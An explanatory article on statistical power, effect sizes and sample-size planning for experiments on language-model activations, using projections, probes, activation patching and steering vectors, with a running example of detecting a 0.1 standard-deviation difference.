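# Statistical power and sample size for detecting small effects in experiments on language-model internals

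## What is measured inside a language model, and what statistical power means

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of examples, and falls as the measurements become noisier. In medicine and psychology, funders and ethics boards often ask for a power calculation before a study starts. Language-model researchers have not had this habit. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reviewed experiments in language technology and found that underpowered ones were common. Low power is also a concern in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it turns input text into output text, where a comparison may rest on a few dozen prompts.

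A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, and at every token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma3-27B, a model from Google, an activation holds 5,376 numbers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore produces 800 activations, and a researcher has to settle which of them to use. Some take the activation at the last token. Others, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), average over all the tokens at one layer, which again leaves one vector per prompt. (Treating the tokens as separate examples is a mistake, because neighbouring tokens resemble one another.)

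### Four measurements, one number per example

A vector of several thousand numbers is awkward to compare between conditions, so most experiments reduce it to a single number. The simplest way is to project it onto a direction, a fixed vector in the same space. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that models represent features as directions of this kind, and mentions work that projects activations onto directions for traits such as sycophancy. To project, one multiplies the activation h and the direction w entry by entry and adds up the products:

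projection = h · w

In two dimensions, projecting the activation (3, 4) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.0. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts an average activation from h before projecting. This shifts every projection by the same amount, so the differences between examples stay the same. A projection doesn't capture variation in the remaining directions. In that paper's data, the direction for truth accounted for about 7.5% of the variance in activations at layer 25, averaged over tasks.

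A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the activation. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained probes of a standard form, logistic regression, to estimate the probability that a case involved a hazard:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe's score is therefore a projection, up to scale and a constant, passed through σ. Raising the input to σ from 0 to 1 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 moves the score only from 0.982 to 0.993. The same small difference between two conditions inside the model can therefore produce very different changes in probe score, which is a reason to compare the values before σ as well.

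Projections and probes only observe. Activation patching intervenes: one replaces an internal value with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt has the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but copies in the activations at one layer from the clean run. If the answer swings back towards Paris, then, in the reading that *Negative Before Positive* (2026) gives of the method, that layer is causally important for the computation. The usual measure is a logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the effect as a share of the behaviour recovered:

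recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 1.5 on the patched run, recovery is 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.5. Asiaee also limits the score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that lowers the logit difference further counts as 0. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patch in the opposite direction. They insert the corrupted value into the clean run and subtract the clean result from the patched one. Their score measures how much corrupting a component changes the result, while Asiaee's measures how much of the behaviour the component can restore. Both methods give one number per pair of prompts.

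A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* builds one for a given word by taking the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracting the average activation over 100 unrelated words. Most of its experiments add four times this vector at layer 37. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing the model's output with and without the vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), a study of models that also take images, uses the change in the log-probability of an emotion word. If steering raises the log-probability of "happy" from −3.0 to −2.6, the effect for that example is +0.4, a rise in probability from about 5.0% to about 7.4%. Researchers can also let the model write a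 reply and score it 1 if the intended behaviour appears and 0 if it does not.

### Why a deterministic model still gives sampling error

When the same prompt is run through the same model twice, the activations are identical apart from rounding differences between machines. Asiaee notes that the network adds no randomness of its own, so fixing the input and the intervention also fixes the activations and the output. Even so, a difference between two sets of prompts may not reflect the model alone, so it still needs error bars.

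That conclusion is correct for a claim about exactly those prompts, but hardly anyone wants to make such a claim. A researcher who compares forty polite questions with forty blunt ones wants to learn about polite and blunt questions in general. The population is all the inputs the claim covers, and the eighty questions are a sample from it. A colleague who wrote eighty other questions would get somewhat different means, even though the model is the same and every forward pass (one run of a text through the layers) is deterministic. This variation from sample to sample is called sampling error.

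Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same idea to tests of what models can do, treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the object of interpretability research as the network together with a distribution of inputs. But researchers seldom draw prompts at random; they write them or fill in a template. The error bar then covers only the prompts that the same procedure could have produced, so a result from one template may not hold on ordinary text, however small the error bar is.

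How large the sampling error is depends on how much the examples differ among themselves. The standard deviation measures this: it is, roughly, the typical distance of a single example from the mean. The standard error measures how far the mean of a whole sample typically lies from the population mean. For n independent examples with standard deviation s,

standard error = s / √n

Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. Adding examples does not shrink the standard deviation, which describes how much the measurement varies across inputs.

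Effects can vary considerably between inputs even when each one is measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. With that much variation, the average over 25 inputs has a standard error of 0.5 / √25, or 10% of the effect. This is precise enough to show that the connection matters, but it makes it much harder to show that the connection matters 5% more in one condition than in another. With a common fast approximation to patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so 25 inputs would give a standard error of more than 20% of the effect.

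Sampled text adds a second source of randomness. When a model writes a reply, a program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the same prompt can lead to different replies. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that a model evaluated twice in this way can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) accordingly:

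variance of the mean = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

In Miller's worked example, answers score 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the variance within a prompt is 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from sampling the text. With 100 prompts and one reply each, the standard error is 0.05. If the researcher can read the probability of the answer directly from the model, the variance within prompts disappears and the standard error falls to about 0.029. Averaging several replies per prompt removes part of that variance. Miller advises against making the model always choose its most likely token. In his example, every probability then becomes 0 or 1, the variance between prompts triples to 1/4, and the standard error returns to 0.05.

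### A running example

In this invented example, a researcher takes bluntly worded questions (set A) and politely worded ones (set B) and projects each prompt's last-token activation at one layer onto a direction. In the population, the projections have a mean of 5.0 for set A and 5.1 for set B. Within each set, they follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1.0.

The researcher fixed the direction in advance, using other prompts. Choosing it from the tested prompts would make the test misleading, because in a space of thousands of dimensions the means of two small samples always differ in some direction, and the line through the means is that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) displays two sets of activations along the line through their means, which is a good way to picture how they separate but would be a misleading basis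 for a test on the same prompts.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (mean of B − mean of A) / standard deviation = (5.1 − 5.0) / 1.0 = 0.1

When the two groups have slightly different standard deviations, researchers pool them into a single value. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation is useful because the scale of activations is arbitrary and varies between models. Doubling the length of the direction would double both the difference and the standard deviation, leaving d at 0.1. d also does not grow with the number of examples, although a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it.

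On a graph, the two curves would almost completely overlap. Someone guessing which set a single projection came from would be right barely more often than by tossing a coin. The difference is between the sets' averages, so detecting it requires averaging over many prompts.

### Errors, power and the minimum detectable effect

Suppose the researcher runs 200 prompts from each set. Each mean has a standard error of 1.0 / √200, about 0.071. The standard errors of two independent means combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.10, which is as large as the true difference.

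A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the population means are equal, and compares the observed difference with what sampling error alone would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for more demanding nulls, such as that a network of the same design with random weights would give an equally strong result. The essay *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* defines the p-value as the probability that random data, meaning data for which the null hypothesis holds, would give an effect at least as strong as the observed one. If the null is equal means, as in this example, an observed difference of 0.25, which is 2.5 standard errors, has a p-value of about 0.012.

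Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a significance level, α, and declares an effect if the p-value falls below it. The usual choice is 0.05, two-sided, so differences in either direction count. In the example, the observed difference must then exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.196. A Type I error is declaring an effect when there is none, and α is the probability of this error when the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error is missing an effect that exists. Its probability, β, depends on the size of the effect, because large effects are harder to miss than small ones.

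Power is 1 − β, the probability of declaring an effect when an effect of a stated size exists. Card and colleagues illustrate it with a population in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. More than 80% of studies that sample 100 people would find a significant preference, compared with only about 30% of studies that sample 25. In the running example, the true difference is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.196, so the observed difference must be almost twice the true one to be significant. This happens about 17% of the time, so about five in six researchers who ran this 400-prompt study without mistakes would find no significant difference. Card and colleagues stress that a significant result would not show that the study was large enough, because studies with low power also sometimes produce one.

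Researchers conventionally call a study adequately powered if its power is at least 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with that probability. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach the significance threshold and another 0.84 so that 80% of repeated samples give estimates beyond it. With 200 prompts per set, the standard error is 0.10, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.10 = 0.28, nearly three times the difference the researcher is looking for.

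Anything that lowers the standard error also lowers the minimum detectable effect. Adding prompts is one way to do this, and sampling more answers per prompt can be another. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions, and the smallest detectable difference between them is 13.2 percentage points with one sampled answer per question and 7.5 with ten. If the prompts are the only source of noise, as they are for a projection, repeated runs don't lower the standard error, and a researcher who wants to detect a difference of 0.1 has to solve the same relation for n.

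## How the required sample size follows from the effect size

The number of examples an experiment needs depends on the difference between the group means (δ), the standard deviation within each group (σ), the significance level and the power. In the running example, δ is 0.1 and σ is 1.0, and 200 prompts per set gave a power of only 17%. Working backwards from the standard error gives the number of prompts that would be enough.

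### From the standard error to the number of examples

With n independent prompts in each group, each mean has a standard error of σ/√n, and the two combine to give the standard error of the difference:

SE = √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ√(2/n)

If the population means are equal, the differences observed in repeated studies form a bell curve around zero, and the rejection threshold is 1.96 × SE, where 1.96 is the z-value for a two-sided α of 0.05.

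A real difference of δ leaves the width of this curve unchanged and moves its centre from zero to δ. Power is the share of the shifted curve that lies beyond the threshold:

power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With 200 prompts per set, δ/SE is 1 and Φ(−0.96) is 0.169, which is the 17% above. The expression leaves out studies that find a significant difference in the wrong direction. The textbook chapter *Power and sample size* treats these as negligible once power exceeds 20%. They make up 0.15% of studies with 200 prompts per set, and about one in a million at 80% power.

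For a power of 80%, δ/SE − 1.96 must equal 0.84, the z-value for that power:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Squaring both sides, solving for n and writing d for δ/σ gives

n per group = 2 × (z for α + z for power)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.1, the formula n = 15.7/d² gives 1,570 prompts per set, or 3,140 in total. At 90% power the second z-value is 1.28 instead of 0.84, which raises the 15.7 to 21.0, so a study of any effect size needs about a third more examples. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommends memorising a rounded version, n = 16s²/d², for when tables and software are unavailable. Here s is the standard deviation and d is the raw difference.

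Halving the effect size quadruples the number of examples needed, because the standard error must also be halved to keep the difference at 2.8 standard errors. Doubling the standard deviation also quadruples the number needed. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in the stored memories of language models, used 172 items and could detect a difference of about 0.033 on its main measure, but the difference it observed was 0.009. Detecting an effect of that size, between three and four times smaller, would have required 10 to 15 times as many items.

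The same relation makes sample sizes for small effects sensitive to the initial guess of the effect size. If the researcher plans for d = 0.10 and the true value is 0.08, the planned 1,570 prompts per set give a power of about 61%. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,450 prompts per set.

### Sample sizes for four effects

The formula treats σ as known, but in practice the researcher estimates it from the same examples. The t-test accounts for this extra uncertainty by using a higher threshold. With 10 examples per group, the threshold is 2.10 standard errors instead of 1.96. Guenther derived a simple correction for the sample size, and Schouten (1999) extended it to groups of different sizes in *Sample size formula with a continuous outcome for unequal group sizes*. For two equal groups at α = 0.05, the correction adds 1.96²/4, or about one example per group.

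| d | Per group, 80% power, simple formula | Per group, 80% power, t-test | Per group, 90% power, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 26 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 394 | 527 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,571 | 2,103 |

Jacob Cohen labelled the first three effect sizes large, medium and small. All entries are rounded up, because rounding down would leave the power slightly below target. Published tables sometimes differ by a few examples. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* lists 1,568 and 2,096 for d = 0.1. Rounding 2.8016, the sum of the two z-values, to 2.80 gives the first figure. These differences don't matter, because nobody knows an effect size that precisely.

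### One group against a fixed value

Some questions involve only one mean. A researcher may want to know whether a steering vector changes the log-probability of a word at all, which means comparing the average change with zero. There is then only one sampling error, and the standard error is σ/√n. Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model* gives the resulting formula, which in terms of d is

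n = (z for α + z for power)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 785 examples, or 787 with the correction for the t-test. The two-group comparison takes four times as many in total, because it estimates two means and each must be more precise to make up for the error in the other.

The formula applies only if the comparison value is exact, as zero is. An average from an earlier experiment has sampling error, so testing against it is a comparison between two groups. If the researcher had measured blunt questions last month, found a mean of 5.0 and now tested polite questions against 5.0 as though it were exact, the test would not account for the error in the earlier mean and would produce too many false positives.

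Paired designs also use the one-group formula, with the difference within each pair as the measurement. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a patching study, used 100 pairs of inputs for each direction and setting. With 100 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80/√100 = 0.28 standard deviations of the patching effect. With the 50 pairs used in an earlier version of the study, it is 0.40. Peak effects differed by a median of only 0.010 between the two versions, and the larger sample mainly narrowed the intervals. The model's accuracy limited the number of pairs available, because the researchers kept a pair only if the model answered both of its prompts correctly.

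### What a given number of examples can detect

Often the number of examples comes first, because a dataset has a certain size or because someone has to write every prompt by hand. The researcher can then turn the two-group formula round and ask which effects the design could find:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(2/n) ≈ 3.96 / √n

The last column of the table below comes from *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter that tabulates the power of the two-sided t-test.

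| Examples per group | Minimum detectable d, simple formula | Minimum detectable d, t-test | Power if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 6.1% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10.8% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 16.9% |

With 10 or 20 examples per group, a test for an effect of 0.1 would come out significant about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no effect.

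### Groups of unequal size

In interpretability one condition is often rare. A model may produce some unwanted behaviour in only 20 of several thousand conversations, while conversations without it are plentiful. For groups of n₁ and n₂ examples,

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays that students wrote with a language model's help, uses this formula to state its detection limits. For the condition with 21 essays in one group and 20 in the other, the limit was 0.875 and the observed difference was 0.22.

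With 20 rare examples and 20 common ones, the minimum detectable effect is 0.89. It falls to 0.70 with 80 common examples, 0.66 with 200, and 0.63 with 1,000. Adding more common examples shrinks the 1/n₂ term towards zero but cannot lower the minimum detectable effect below 2.80/√20 = 0.626, because the mean of the rare group is still estimated from 20 observations.

Twenty rare examples and an unlimited supply of common ones give as much power as 40 examples in each of two equal groups. Collecting three or four common examples for every rare one achieves most of the possible gain. To detect an effect of 0.1, the researcher would need at least 785 rare examples. This is the same as the one-group figure because, with unlimited common examples, their mean is in effect known exactly.

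When both conditions are equally easy to collect, an even split is best. With 200 examples, a researcher can detect an effect of 0.40 if they are split 100 and 100, but no effect smaller than 0.66 if they are split 20 and 180. *Getting started with the pwr package*, Ford's introduction to power calculations in the statistical language R, gives the example of a survey that already has 763 answers from one group and is meant to detect a standardized difference of 0.2. The other group must supply 265 answers, for a total of 1,028, whereas two equal groups would need only 786 in total.

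Unequal group sizes also make the choice of standard deviation more important. The classic t-test pools the two groups into a single standard deviation, which the larger group dominates. If 20 rare examples have a standard deviation of 2, 200 common ones have a standard deviation of 1, and the means are equal, the true standard error of the difference is √(4/20 + 1/200), or about 0.45, but the pooled estimate is about 0.26. The test then gives a false positive in about a quarter of studies instead of one in twenty. Welch's t-test uses each group's own standard deviation and largely avoids this problem. In raw units, the floor on the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times the rare group's own standard deviation, divided by √20.

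### Comparing proportions

When each example scores 0 or 1, as steered replies often do, the group mean is a proportion p. Its standard deviation follows from p itself: √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when p is 50% and 0.22 when p is 5%. The same gap in percentage points is therefore easier to detect near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Cohen's h takes account of this by transforming each proportion before subtracting:

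h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the sampling error is about the same everywhere. This lets h replace d in the formulas, so n per group ≈ 15.7/h².

Ford compares two differences of five percentage points. Detecting 55% against 50% (h = 0.100) takes 1,565 examples per group, while detecting 10% against 5% (h = 0.192) takes 424. If a steering vector raises the rate of a behaviour from 50% to 55%, the effect is therefore about as hard to detect as a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a projection.

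As before, the calculation can be reversed to find the smallest effect a given sample size can detect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its groups of 200 could detect an h of 0.28 or more, and that an h of 0.20 would have needed 393 per group. Smaller groups can detect only much larger effects. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether emotional framing changes a model's decisions, had 20 replicates per condition and an approval rate of about 35%. It gives the minimum detectable difference as 44 percentage points, but its formula yields 42. Approval would have had to rise from, say, 15% to 57% for a single condition to be likely to detect the change. Pooling all 14,618 decisions lowered the minimum to about 2 points, still far above the effects observed in single conditions, which were about a tenth of a point.

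### Where the normal approximation fails

All these formulas assume that the difference between two sample means follows a bell curve. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for almost any measurement given enough independent examples, but how many are enough depends on the measurement.

If the values follow a normal distribution, the t-test keeps its false-positive rate at 5% with any number of examples. The only problem with small samples is that the simple formula overstates the power. When Lehr's rule gives 80% power, the true power he calculated is 72% with 6 examples per group, 76% with 10 and 78% with 16. Above 20 per group, the error is about one percentage point.

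The usual 95% confidence interval is less reliable when each score is 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of a model whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. It did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Since a test rejects a value exactly when the interval excludes it, a nominal 5% test with 100 questions would make Type I errors about 7.5% of the time on average. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers compute by resampling the data many times, also contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

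The failure is most obvious when every example has the same score. If a steering vector produces the intended behaviour in 0 of 20 replies, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never occurs. For the same data, the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single proportion, runs from 0% to 16%. For a difference between two proportions, they recommend Bayesian intervals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looked for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, instead used the Agresti–Caffo method, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before computing the interval. For 0 of 20 against 0 of 20, this gives an interval from about −12 to +12 percentage points, where the usual method gives one of zero width.

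Bowyer and colleagues warn in their title against using the approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but they deliberately set no cut-off, because how many are enough depends on the data. Their simulations concern benchmark scores, not activations. The warning applies directly to experiments that score replies as 0 or 1, and less to projections with a roughly symmetric spread.

The formula is less reliable for internal measurements that are usually zero and occasionally large. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on 2% of prompts and 0 on the rest, which gives it a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. In a sample of 20 prompts, there is a 67% chance that the feature never appears, in which case the sample mean and standard deviation are both zero. Even 200 prompts contain only about four appearances, and one more or fewer changes the estimated mean by a quarter. For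 such data, the formula's n may still be roughly right when it is in the thousands, but the calculation has little meaning when n is only a few dozen.

Milder skew does less harm when the groups are equal in size and similar in shape, because the skew in one mean then largely cancels the skew in the other. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, checks the skewness of the differences and recommends testing the median instead of the mean when the skewness exceeds 0.5. The paper also notes that a sample mean can vary widely when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The median varies less, but it measures something different. The invented feature has a median of 0 whether it appears on 2% or 4% of prompts, so a test of medians would never detect that its frequency had doubled.

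### Power by simulation

Researchers can use simulation to estimate power when the formulas don't work or the design has no formula. The researcher writes a short program that generates artificial data with a known effect, applies the intended test and records whether the result is significant. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of significant results estimates the power.

For the running example, the program draws 1,571 values from a normal distribution with mean 5.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and another 1,571 from one with mean 5.1 and the same standard deviation. It then runs a t-test on the two sets and records whether the p-value is below 0.05. In 10,000 repetitions, about 8,000 should be significant, which gives an estimated power of about 80%. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points.

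One repetition of an experiment does not show whether its sample size is large enough. *Power and Sample Size*, a chapter of an online textbook on study design, draws two groups whose means differ by 0.1 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.44 with 15 values per group and 0.005 with 1,000. But the power with 1,000 per group is only about 61%, so roughly two draws in five would have failed to show the difference.

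The marginaleffects tutorial *Power Analysis* simulates power with 500 repetitions. For 100 examples split randomly between two groups and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, separate runs gave power estimates of 17%, 18% and 19%. The t-test table in *How big a sample do I need?* lists 16.8% for 50 examples per group. Halving the noise raised the simulated power to 52%, and doubling it lowered the power to 6%.

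A simulation should also include runs with the effect set to zero. The share of significant results in those runs is the false-positive rate, and if it is well above 5%, the power estimate can't be trusted. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment on how well trading agents pool what they know, ran this check on a regression method that allows for related observations and found false-positive rates between 4% and 7%. For one group of treatments, power never reached 80% within the simulated range, and the study reports no minimum detectable effect for them.

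Simulation is especially useful when the analysis does more than compare two means. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a survey experiment, was planned to have 90% power for an effect of 0.15. The two-group formula gives 21.0/0.15², or 934 people per group. But other variables measured on the same people were expected to explain half of the variance in the outcome. Adjusting for them removes that half, which reduces the requirement to about 467. The simulation led to a target of 500. An experiment on activations could adjust for prompt length in the same way, if length explains much of the variation in the projection.

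*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measured persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, had 0-or-1 outcomes and several conditions, and it simulated power separately for each level of its analysis. With 40 runs in a single cell of the design, no effect below 40 percentage points reached 80% power. The formula gives a similar minimum detectable difference of 44 points if the 40 runs are split evenly between two groups and the rates are near 50%. The estimates that pooled all model pairs and environments could detect effects of 2 to 3 points.

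The artificial data can be non-normal. Zhu and colleagues recommend simulating from the distribution of the scores when the researcher knows it and otherwise resampling the observed scores with replacement. To plan for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, one can resample projections from a pilot study, add the shift to one group and run the test. Resampling preserves the skew and outliers in the pilot data but cannot reproduce any that the pilot missed. For example, a pilot of 20 prompts will usually miss a feature that appears on 2% of prompts.

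## What Cohen's benchmarks imply for an effect of 0.1

A sample-size calculation starts from an effect size, and many researchers take theirs from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a standardized difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.1 is half the size he called small. Cohen did not think these labels could settle whether an effect matters. They are especially hard to apply to activations, because the standard deviation used to divide the difference depends so much on how the researcher sets up the experiment.

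### Where 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 came from

Cohen first needed the labels for his 1962 survey of other people's studies. According to Replication Index's *Studies in Psychology are Underpowered and We Know it Since Cohen (1962)* (2025), he examined 78 articles from a psychology journal, in which researchers had mostly chosen sample sizes by tradition or convenience. To calculate the studies' power, he had to assume effect sizes, so he made up conventional values, including 0.5 for a medium difference between two means. The average power to detect a medium effect was 0.48.

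Cohen kept the labels "small", "medium" and "large" in his 1969 handbook of power analysis, and after some early adjustments he left their values unchanged from the 1977 edition onwards. In *A Power Primer* (1992), he explained that a medium effect should be "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". A small effect should be noticeably smaller than that but not trivial, and a large effect should be as far above medium as a small one is below it. He chose the numbers subjectively, though later surveys found that medium was close to the average effect in various fields.

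In the handbook's examples, an effect of 0.2 is roughly the gap in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and 0.5 is the gap between 14- and 18-year-olds. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, a medium effect (0.5) is 7.5 points. An effect of 0.1 would be 1.5 points, too small to notice from meeting people in the two groups.

In the handbook's 1988 edition, Cohen warned that the terms are relative to the field and the research method, that the values rested on his own intuition, and that researchers should use them only when they have no better basis for an estimate. People who later cited him left out much of this. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, describes a popular rule of thumb for sample sizes based on the assumption, attributed to Cohen, that the typical social-science study has a medium effect. Cohen had actually written that many effects in personality,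 social and clinical psychology were likely to be small. Lakens adds that G\*Power, a common program for power calculations, defaults to a medium effect, which in his experience is the value people enter most often.

Planning for Cohen's medium effect of 0.5 leads to 64 examples per group, which gives only about 9% power to detect a true effect of 0.1. Planning for his small effect of 0.2 leads to 393 per group, which gives about 29% power.

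### A correlation of 0.1 is not a d of 0.1

*A Power Primer* also lists benchmarks for correlations: 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. This is an easy way to conclude, wrongly, that a d of 0.1 is "small" in Cohen's sense. To compare the two scales, code group A as 0 and group B as 1, and correlate the code with the measurement. For groups of equal size, the correlation r is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

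Cohen's benchmarks for a small correlation (r = 0.1) and a small difference (d = 0.2) are nearly the same size. By the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²), an r of 0.1 corresponds to a d of 0.201, and a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 0.0995. A d of 0.1 corresponds to an r of 0.050, about half of either benchmark.

The sample sizes also nearly match. Cohen lists 783 examples for detecting a correlation of 0.1 and 393 per group, or 786 in total, for a d of 0.2. A d of 0.1 takes about 3,140 in total, so a researcher who used the correlation row for a d of 0.1 would collect a quarter of the examples needed. The medium and large benchmarks differ more between the two measures. A medium d of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.243, below the medium benchmark of 0.3, and a large d of 0.8 corresponds to 0.371, below the large benchmark of 0.5.

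The conversion also depends on how common each condition is. If the groups make up shares p and q of the examples, 1/(pq) replaces the 4 in the formula. With one polite prompt for every nine blunt ones, a d of 0.1 gives a correlation of only 0.03, although the means and standard deviations of the two groups are unchanged.

### What a difference of 0.1 looks like

If projections in the running example are normally distributed, a randomly drawn polite prompt has a higher projection than a randomly drawn blunt one with probability Φ(0.1/√2), or 52.8%. This is because the difference between the two projections has a mean of 0.1 and, since both vary, a standard deviation of √2.

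Now suppose someone has to guess the type of a single prompt from its projection. The best threshold lies halfway between the means, at 5.05. Each group's mean is 0.05 standard deviations from it, so the guess is right with probability Φ(0.05), or 52.0%. Out of 100 polite and 100 blunt prompts, the threshold would classify about 104 correctly, compared with 100 for guessing. (How many examples it takes to show that a probe beats chance is a separate calculation.)

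| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group membership | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.243 | 0.371 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.25% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| Chance that a random member of the higher group exceeds one of the lower | 52.8% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy of the best threshold | 52.0% | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
| Overlap of the two curves | 96.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 68.9% |

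The overlap in the last row is the share of each curve's area that lies under the other. For d = 0.1, the table implies a non-overlap of 4.0%, but Cohen's handbook gives 7.7% because he divided by the area that the two curves cover together.

All these figures assume bell curves with equal standard deviations. They can mislead for a feature that is usually zero, such as the invented one that has the value 10 on a few prompts and 0 on the rest. If blunt and polite prompts are equally common, and the feature appears on 2% of blunt prompts and 4% of polite ones, d is about 0.12 and the best threshold classifies 51% of prompts correctly. But when the feature appears, the prompt is polite two times out of three. A researcher who looked only at d would miss that the feature is quite informative on the few prompts where it is active.

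### Why the same shift can be 0.1 or 1.0

Cohen's handbook includes an example in which d can be 0.1. Two religious groups score 280 and 270 on an improvised scale of attitudes to the United Nations. The ten-point difference gives a d of 0.1 if the standard deviation is 100, but 2.0 if it is 5.

Vanhove (2017), in *Abandoning standardised effect sizes and opening up other roads to power*, argues against standardized effects because they mix the raw effect, which the researcher can't change, with the variability of the data, which the researcher often can. Two studies that find the same raw difference may appear to contradict each other because one sampled a more varied population. People who treat d as a fixed property of the phenomenon tend to think that collecting more examples is the only way to gain power.

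The variability of activations depends mainly on the prompts. Suppose differences in topic account for 99% of the variance in the projection in the running example. Across all topics the standard deviation is 1.0, so the shift of 0.1 is a d of 0.1. Among prompts on a single topic the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so the same shift is a d of 1.0. The comparison across topics needs 1,571 prompts per set. The single-topic comparison needs only 17, but it supports a conclusion about only that topic.

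The same shift can also give a different d at different layers. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a shift along a direction can persist while later layers add unrelated variation. If a shift of 0.1 is present at two layers, and the projections have a standard deviation of 0.5 at the earlier layer and 2.0 at the later one, d falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A plot of d by layer would show the effect decreasing, even though the shift stayed the same and only the standard deviation grew.

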